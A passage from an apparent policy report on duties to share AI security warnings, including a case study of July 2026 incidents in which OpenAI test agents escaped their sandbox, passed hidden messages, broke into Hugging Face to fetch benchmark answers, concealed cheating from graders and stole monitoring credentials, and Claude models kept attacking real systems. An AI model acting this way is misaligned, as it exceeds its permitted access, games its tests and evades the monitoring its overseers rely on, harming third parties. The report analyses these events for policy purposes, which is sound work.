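Under a different programme, CISA, the cybersecurity agency, works with makers to repair flaws that outsiders report to the government. Here too, the law allows action but does not require it. According to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, the homeland security secretary "may" develop and follow procedures for coordinating disclosure.

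### AI-ISAC and Gold Eagle

The Trump administration has planned two bodies that could send warnings to companies. In July 2025 its AI Action Plan called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC), led by the Department of Homeland Security. It would be the first such centre for a technology rather than an industry, as Cybersecurity Dive points out. AI companies would exchange information about threats and brief the government, which could alert hospitals, banks and others. Banerjee and Aarne want national security agencies to share intelligence with developers through the centre too.

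In February 2026 the AI information-sharing centre was still the subject of a draft memo. Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, knew of no launch date and said the government did not want to duplicate what companies already had (Nextgov, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*). The centre does not appear to have opened by early December.

That June, with no such centre in place, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told the Treasury secretary about a way round the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5. The government asked Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models. When Anthropic refused, the government imposed export controls that led the company to remove them from public use worldwide. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had blocked the method.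 Anthropic said it was working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of such flaws. Officials had no agreed scale for judging how serious Jassy's warning was, and nothing limited what they could do with it.

The second body, *Gold Eagle*, does exist. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the Treasury 30 days to work with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director to form a clearing house for software flaws. The White House announced Gold Eagle on 14 July.

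Gold Eagle takes in reports of flaws that people have found using AI, checks them and merges duplicates. Reports that qualify become cases on VINCE, an older platform at Carnegie Mellon University where finders, software makers and officials arrange a repair before they publish the flaw. This coordination is the best-tested part of the scheme. National Law Review notes that the university's coordination centre has done this work since 1988 and that VINCE accepts some anonymous reports.

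Everything companies do in Gold Eagle is voluntary, including submitting flaws. SC Media describes it as a way to coordinate repairs, not order them. The executive order sets no deadline for warning companies at risk. The White House declined to name the participants, describing them only as open-source software partners and critical infrastructure companies (Gold, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said developers of open-source AI models were also taking part (Reuters, *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*). SC Media expected Anthropic to join.

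At the launch, the White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle had begun to receive and rank flaws, but gave no figures. In mid-August CISA and the Treasury released the software that sorts the reports. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* reports that it supplements companies' own programmes. The government seems to have published no results by early December, so outsiders cannot tell how many repairs Gold Eagle has sped up.

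Security specialists interviewed by Cybersecurity Dive a month after the launch saw the most promise in telling people which flaws to repair first. The government knows which industries foreign hackers are targeting, while software makers generally do not. The specialists doubted much of the rest. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, warned that the university's centre had too few analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. She also called a central store of unrepaired flaws a "juicy target" for attackers. Alex Stamos, another security executive, thought companies were already doing the job well.

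Several of them also questioned the choice of the Treasury, which has less experience than CISA of working with researchers. But CISA had lost staff and influence, and sources cited in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) described it as short of resources and leaders. The Treasury also has security problems. Bracken's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (2026) reports that bank regulators answered questions in Congress on 1 December after a breach of a Treasury system, though not necessarily one that Gold Eagle uses.

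Banks may also hesitate to submit flaws because doing so could expose them to regulators or lawsuits, according to a lawyer cited in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026). The 2015 cyber law offers some protection, but only while Congress keeps it in force.

Gold Eagle handles flaws in software, so it would not substitute for the AI-ISAC even if it worked perfectly. A developer could report the flaw that an AI agent used to escape from a test, but Gold Eagle has no obvious way to take a report about the agent's attempt to escape.

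A new task force may change these arrangements. In October 2026 Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA was absent from the project. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the group has 120 days to advise the president. It also reports that the group's charter proposes examining whether AI companies should have to tell the government about security breaches, which would be another duty on companies to inform the state.

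### Warnings between countries

AI testing institutes in several countries belong to an international network. The British and American institutes have the best access to leading developers, so the others depend on what these two pass on. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes that the two institutes check whether information could contain a company's secrets and whether leaking it could help somebody build more capable or more dangerous AI. If both answers are no, they would share the information with the network. If either is yes, they would withhold it from the network, though they might give it to a trusted ally. They would decide unclear cases one by one.

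| Tier | Examples |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons from running an institute; standards for testing and managing risk; testing software; definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case | Early research; forecasts; detailed testing methods; test results once the model is public |
| Withhold by default | Cyber incidents at developers; test results before release; access to unreleased models; model weights |

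Thurnherr favours caution because developers may stop volunteering information to an institute that passes it on too freely, and because criminals can learn from a testing method designed to bring out a model's dangerous abilities how to do the same.

But under these tiers, the network does not receive the most urgent warnings. If thieves stole a model's weights from a Californian developer, the institutes in Japan and France would want to prepare for attacks that used the model. Thurnherr allows that the institutes could share less detailed reports. A message that criminals had a model with certain abilities would be enough to start preparations, and it would not need to include how the thieves got in.

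Rival states have even less reason to share information with each other. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents. The two governments do not seem to have published what counts as an incident, who answers messages on the channel or whether either side must send them.

Governments have made a firmer commitment to warn each other of nuclear accidents. In April 1986 the Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl disaster until a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. Five months afterwards, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others at once if an accident could spread dangerous radiation to them. China and the United States have both joined, but opted out of its procedures for settling disputes. Concealing a nuclear accident is risky because neighbouring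 countries can detect the radiation, whereas an AI model that escaped its developer's control might leave nothing that a foreign government could measure.

A working channel between governments is useful only if the recipient is willing to answer and believe the message. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. In March 2024, American officials warned Russia that extremists might attack a concert in Moscow. President Putin dismissed public warnings from Western countries as blackmail, and three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near the city.

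### Enforcing a duty against the state

Fines can make companies report, but they put less pressure on agencies because they only move public money from one budget to another. Agencies may also face few consequences for missing deadlines, as CISA's overdue rule on cyber incident reports suggests.

Courts can help enforce a government body's duties if the law is specific. Americans generally cannot sue their government over decisions that the law leaves to officials' judgement. But in 1988 the Supreme Court let the family of a child who had caught polio from a vaccine sue, because they alleged that officials had broken definite rules on approving vaccines. By the same reasoning, a duty to report a flaw to every known user within 24 hours would be easier to enforce than a duty to share it "as appropriate". The final section of Executive Order 14409 rules out enforcing the order in court.

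Secrecy also makes these duties hard to enforce, because people cannot sue over a warning they never knew existed. Since 2015 a directive has required American intelligence agencies to warn a person, American or foreign, when they learn that someone intends to kill, seriously injure or kidnap that person. Agencies can waive the duty, for example to protect a source. In October 2018 Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul, and press reports suggested that American intelligence had known of a plan to capture him. Campaigners asked for records of whether the agencies had considered warning him. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled that the agencies did not have to say whether such records existed.

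Auditors with security clearance can see information that courts and the public cannot. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, an independent senior judge, reviews GCHQ's process for deciding which software flaws to keep secret. American inspectors general have similar access and used it to discover how late some of CISA's warnings had reached the Treasury.

Legislators can demand reports and cut budgets, but they depend on what agencies tell them. A 2019 US law requires annual figures on the process for deciding whether the government discloses software flaws it knows about. According to the public part of the 2023 report, the government disclosed 39 flaws, ten of which it had kept secret in earlier years. The number it still keeps secret is classified, so the public cannot tell what share of the known flaws was disclosed.

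Lawmakers could make audits more effective by requiring an agency to record its reason whenever it withholds a warning from someone at risk. Suppose an agency withheld 1,000 warnings in a year, 50 of them wrongly. An inspector who read 50 of the records at random would have a more than 90% chance of finding at least one mistake. The inspector would not find warnings that nobody at the agency had recognised, because no one would have recorded a decision about them.

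## The July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident as a test of the rules

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other AI developers. OpenAI had evidence that its models were breaking their limits, and Hugging Face had evidence of a break-in by an unknown AI. Four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, the two companies discovered they were investigating the same event.

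The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use flaws in software. They inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers and tried to retrieve them. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the models ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. An internal research model, which OpenAI never meant to release, did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, with fewer safeguards than the commercially available version has.

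### Who knew what, and when

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Company | What it knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | OpenAI | A team saw agents leaving each other messages in a shared software service and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | OpenAI | A monitoring tool raised an alert; staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and let the test continue |
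| 5 July | OpenAI | Staff found that someone had taken control of the software service, and shut it down |
| 6 July | OpenAI | It reported the flaw to JFrog, the maker of the software; hacking tests resumed the next day |
| 11–13 July | Neither | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face | It detected and stopped the intrusion, and told law enforcement |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | It published a notice saying that an AI agent had attacked it, but that it did not know which model was behind the agent |
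| 17 July | OpenAI | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | OpenAI | A new alert led it to stop the tests; it saw no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Both | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials (access keys) among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them; Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in |
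| 21 July | OpenAI | It announced that its models were responsible |

The published dates differ in a few places, but the overall order of events is the same. OpenAI presented a timeline in a talk at a security conference in August. Willison's summary, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), gives 16 July rather than 17 July for OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face, and 4 July rather than 6 July for the report to JFrog. The 4 July entry covers several steps, so Willison may have grouped later ones with the first.

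Hugging Face dates the start of the attack earlier than OpenAI does. Its technical timeline, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, runs from 9 to 13 July because it includes the agents' preparations on an outside computer. In a notice published on a Thursday, Hugging Face said only that it had detected the attack "earlier this week".

On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace some stolen keys, and Hugging Face's answer revealed the connection, though neither company had planned to compare evidence. Hugging Face then added that its own investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account the agents had used. If Hugging Face had already recognised the server name on 17 July, when OpenAI asked about its data, the companies could have made the connection three days sooner. Neither has said publicly when Hugging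 Face found the name.

OpenAI's main problem earlier on was that staff saw events without understanding what they meant. The technical report acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the agents' message board or appreciate its significance when they dealt with the takeover of 5 July. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

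Most of the evidence about what OpenAI knew before July comes from OpenAI. It gave outside investigators limited access, and they agreed not to examine whether the company had acted properly on what it knew and when, according to Mission Local. OpenAI's account is unflattering, which makes it more credible, and Hugging Face's records support the July dates. State attorneys general may test the rest of the account. Alabama's has subpoenaed OpenAI, and others have asked it to preserve documents.

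### Applying the reporting rules

None of the reporting duties in force in July 2026 required anyone to connect the two investigations.

| Rule | Did it apply? | Start of the clock, and deadline | Recipient | Must the recipient tell the other company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Probably | 20 July; 25 July under the code of practice | The EU's AI Office | No |
| SB 53, incident reports | No, according to the state | 20 July; 4 August if it had applied | California's Office of Emergency Services | No |
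| SB 53, summaries of internal risks | Probably | No incident clock; every three months or on another agreed schedule | The same office | No |
| NIS2 | Only if an EU country's version covered Hugging Face | When Hugging Face became aware; early warning within 24 hours | A national response team or authority | No |

The American law on critical infrastructure and New York's RAISE Act were not yet in force, and the AI Act's duty on high-risk systems did not begin until August. Data protection laws might have required Hugging Face to report if the agents had taken personal data, but only to a regulator and the people affected. Hugging Face's report to the police did not reveal whose agents they were.

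The EU code's five-day limit for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach started on 20 July, when OpenAI learned that its models were probably involved in the break-in. European Commission officials said on 31 July that both OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before making them public (Foo, 2026). OpenAI therefore seems to have informed the Commission within the time limit, although an informal briefing may not be the full report the code requires.

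A stricter reading would start OpenAI's reporting period on 5 July, when staff found the takeover of the company's own software service. If that was already a serious breach, the report was due on 10 July, the day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. But the AI Office would have had no duty to warn anyone, and nothing in the table suggests that OpenAI knew then which company was in danger.

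The Commission could not yet fine developers for breaking this duty, and The Next Web reports that the unit in charge had 36 people. Reporting carries less legal risk than a company might fear because, according to act legal, the Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

OpenAI has used the EU procedure to report another event. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes a disused German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over in the spring and used to send each other messages. The Commission confirmed that it had received a report but would not say when, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed it promptly.

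Jonathan Snow, a senior official at California's Office of Emergency Services, said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the state's rule. The Institute for Law & AI concluded that three of the law's four types of critical safety incident did not apply. Those three require death, injury or a catastrophe.

The fourth type, in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls, is harder to rule out. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to hide their cheating from the software that graded them, and ExploitGym tests hacking rather than deception. But OpenAI saw little sign that the models had tried to mislead human reviewers, and the law also requires that the deception materially increase catastrophic risk. The duty covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial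 Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). OpenAI has described the research model only as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

Even if the California duty had applied, OpenAI could have waited to report the incident until 4 August, two weeks after it told the public. The state could then have passed the report to the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), but it had no duty to tell Hugging Face.

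The summaries of internal risks might have reached California earlier. They are due every three months unless the developer specifies another schedule, according to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a page from Cal OES, the state's emergency office. A summary at the end of June could have mentioned the agents' unauthorised internet access, but only if its writers had known about it and thought it important.

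*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks California should have adopted an earlier, broader bill that the governor vetoed. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends the law as a first step but calls on California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. In August OpenAI itself asked for a stronger law that would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its secrets, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The passages Engadget quotes do not include a duty to warn the other company.

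### What a clearing house could have changed

If Hugging Face had been required to send the technical traces of the attack to a clearing house within 24 hours of detecting it, and the clearing house had forwarded them to AI developers the same day, OpenAI would have received them by 17 July at the latest. If the traces had included the name of OpenAI's server, the company could have recognised its part in the attack without a long search.

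The agents had finished with Hugging Face by then, but the tests at OpenAI were still running. On 19 July agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. An earlier match could have led OpenAI to stop the tests before this happened, and could also have helped other victims. The agents had used four accounts on four other services during the attack on Hugging Face, and on 28 July OpenAI was still finding a few such cases and notifying the services' owners (OpenAI, 2026).

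Hugging Face could have sent the traces to developers. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was in force in July 2026 and would have protected it from lawsuits over sharing them. OpenAI was a party to the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, but Hugging Face was not.

A duty to report near misses could have produced a warning much earlier. If developers had 72 hours to report any agent that escaped its test environment, OpenAI's report would have been due around 29 May, six weeks before the break-in. Staff could have seen and reported the unauthorised internet access without understanding what the agents were planning. The clearing house could then have told other developers to check their own tests.

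OpenAI would have had more trouble warning Hugging Face. It later discovered that agents in other training runs had used exposed Hugging Face credentials in May and created a repository on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the July attack, and it is unclear whether anyone noticed at the time. If someone had noticed and told Hugging Face, it might have searched its site for other exposed credentials. The agents in the July attack found 14 sets in a public dataset there.

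OpenAI's report to JFrog went to the right recipient but could not prevent the harm. OpenAI told the company about the flaw one day after finding the takeover. Two days later, agents reached the internet through a different flaw in the same software. JFrog eventually credited OpenAI with finding eight flaws, according to Willison (2026). Telling a software maker about a flaw helps it protect its customers but does not warn the companies that an agent might attack next. Gold Eagle would have had the same limitation, even if it had opened in time.

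No reporting duty would have been fast enough once the attack on Hugging Face had begun. The agents went from running their first command on one of its servers to controlling several groups of servers in under 13 hours, so a company could have met a 24-hour reporting deadline and still reported too late. OpenAI believes the monitoring it introduced afterwards would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. If so, better monitoring inside OpenAI would have protected Hugging Face more than any rule about what the two companies had to tell each other.

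The safeguards on commercial AI models were another kind of barrier for Hugging Face. It first sent its records of the attack to these models for analysis, but the safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then used an open-weight model on its own computers. A clearing house could arrange in advance for verified victims to get help from developers' models. OpenAI provided such help to Hugging Face after the incident.

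### Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to discover incidents of its own. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July, two days after the announcement. By the next day, Anthropic had found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during six of the runs. The earliest incidents dated from April.

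Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The models did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, and neither company knew. The models mostly assumed that the real systems they found were part of the exercise. One model kept attacking after recognising that a target was real, while another stopped.

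| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic and three organisations |
|---|---|---|
| How the models reached the internet | They broke through the barriers around the test | The test environment had been left open by mistake |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face, which saw the break-in but not its source | Anthropic; the two organisations it had reached by 30 July had noticed nothing |
| How long the incident went undetected | A few days | Up to about three months |
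| How the companies made contact | OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace stolen credentials | Anthropic notified the victims after its review |

The two organisations that had not noticed anything depended entirely on Anthropic to tell them, so a clearing house that relied on victims' reports would have learned nothing from them. A duty to review test records regularly could have saved months. A duty to warn victims within 24 hours would have saved about two days, because Anthropic identified the incidents on a Friday and sent notices the following Monday.

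A simpler exchange might have prevented the incidents. If Irregular and Anthropic had each been required to confirm in writing whether the environment was connected to the internet, and to check the connection before every test, one of them would probably have spotted the mistake. The EU's rules on written agreements between suppliers and makers of high-risk systems are based on similar reasoning, but they were not in force and were not written for a developer's dealings with a testing company.

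California's threshold would probably have excluded these incidents too, since Anthropic reported no deaths or injuries. If the incidents counted as serious breaches under the EU's code, Anthropic had five days to report them, from 24 to 29 July. The Commission confirmed that Anthropic had informed it before the public announcement on 30 July, but did not say on which day.

Anthropic's review is the best evidence in these events for passing warnings on to other developers. Anthropic had overlooked the incidents since April, and found them within a day of starting to look for a problem like OpenAI's. A report in late May about OpenAI's agents might have prompted the same search two months earlier, though a confidential notice about unauthorised internet access might have seemed less urgent than front-page news of a break-in. Meta also announced in the following weeks that its models had hacked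 real systems during tests.

### Was voluntary contact enough?

Opponents of a new duty can point out that the companies connected the evidence on their own. OpenAI did so one day after the 19 July alert and told the public a day later. California's deadline would have allowed much more time. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation. On 20 July, OpenAI also voluntarily disclosed a less serious event, in which another model escaped a test environment and posted to the code-hosting site GitHub before OpenAI paused it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

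OpenAI called Hugging Face because it had found Hugging Face's credentials, and it would have had the same reason to call if Hugging Face had not issued a public notice. A legal duty to share warnings might have slowed the conversation by bringing in lawyers.

This argument is strong for the days after 19 July but weaker for the eight weeks before. OpenAI had signs of trouble during those weeks, but its published account mentions no warning to anyone outside the company except its report of a flaw to JFrog. Both companies also had unusually good reasons to talk, since Hugging Face needed to know who had attacked it and OpenAI needed the stolen keys replaced. A developer whose agent has left no stolen keys to replace, and whose victim has noticed nothing, could avoid a scandal by staying silent.

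After the disclosure, OpenAI also faced the subpoena from Alabama, and Schneier asked why prosecutors were not charging it under the American law against computer hacking. These consequences may make the next developer more reluctant to call a victim. A limit on how shared information may be used could reduce that reluctance, but legislators would have to decide whether a company that let its models break into another deserves the protection.

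One incident cannot show how often voluntary contact works. The public knows about the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident because the two companies compared their evidence. If two other companies each held half the evidence of a similar incident and never spoke, neither would know enough to announce it.
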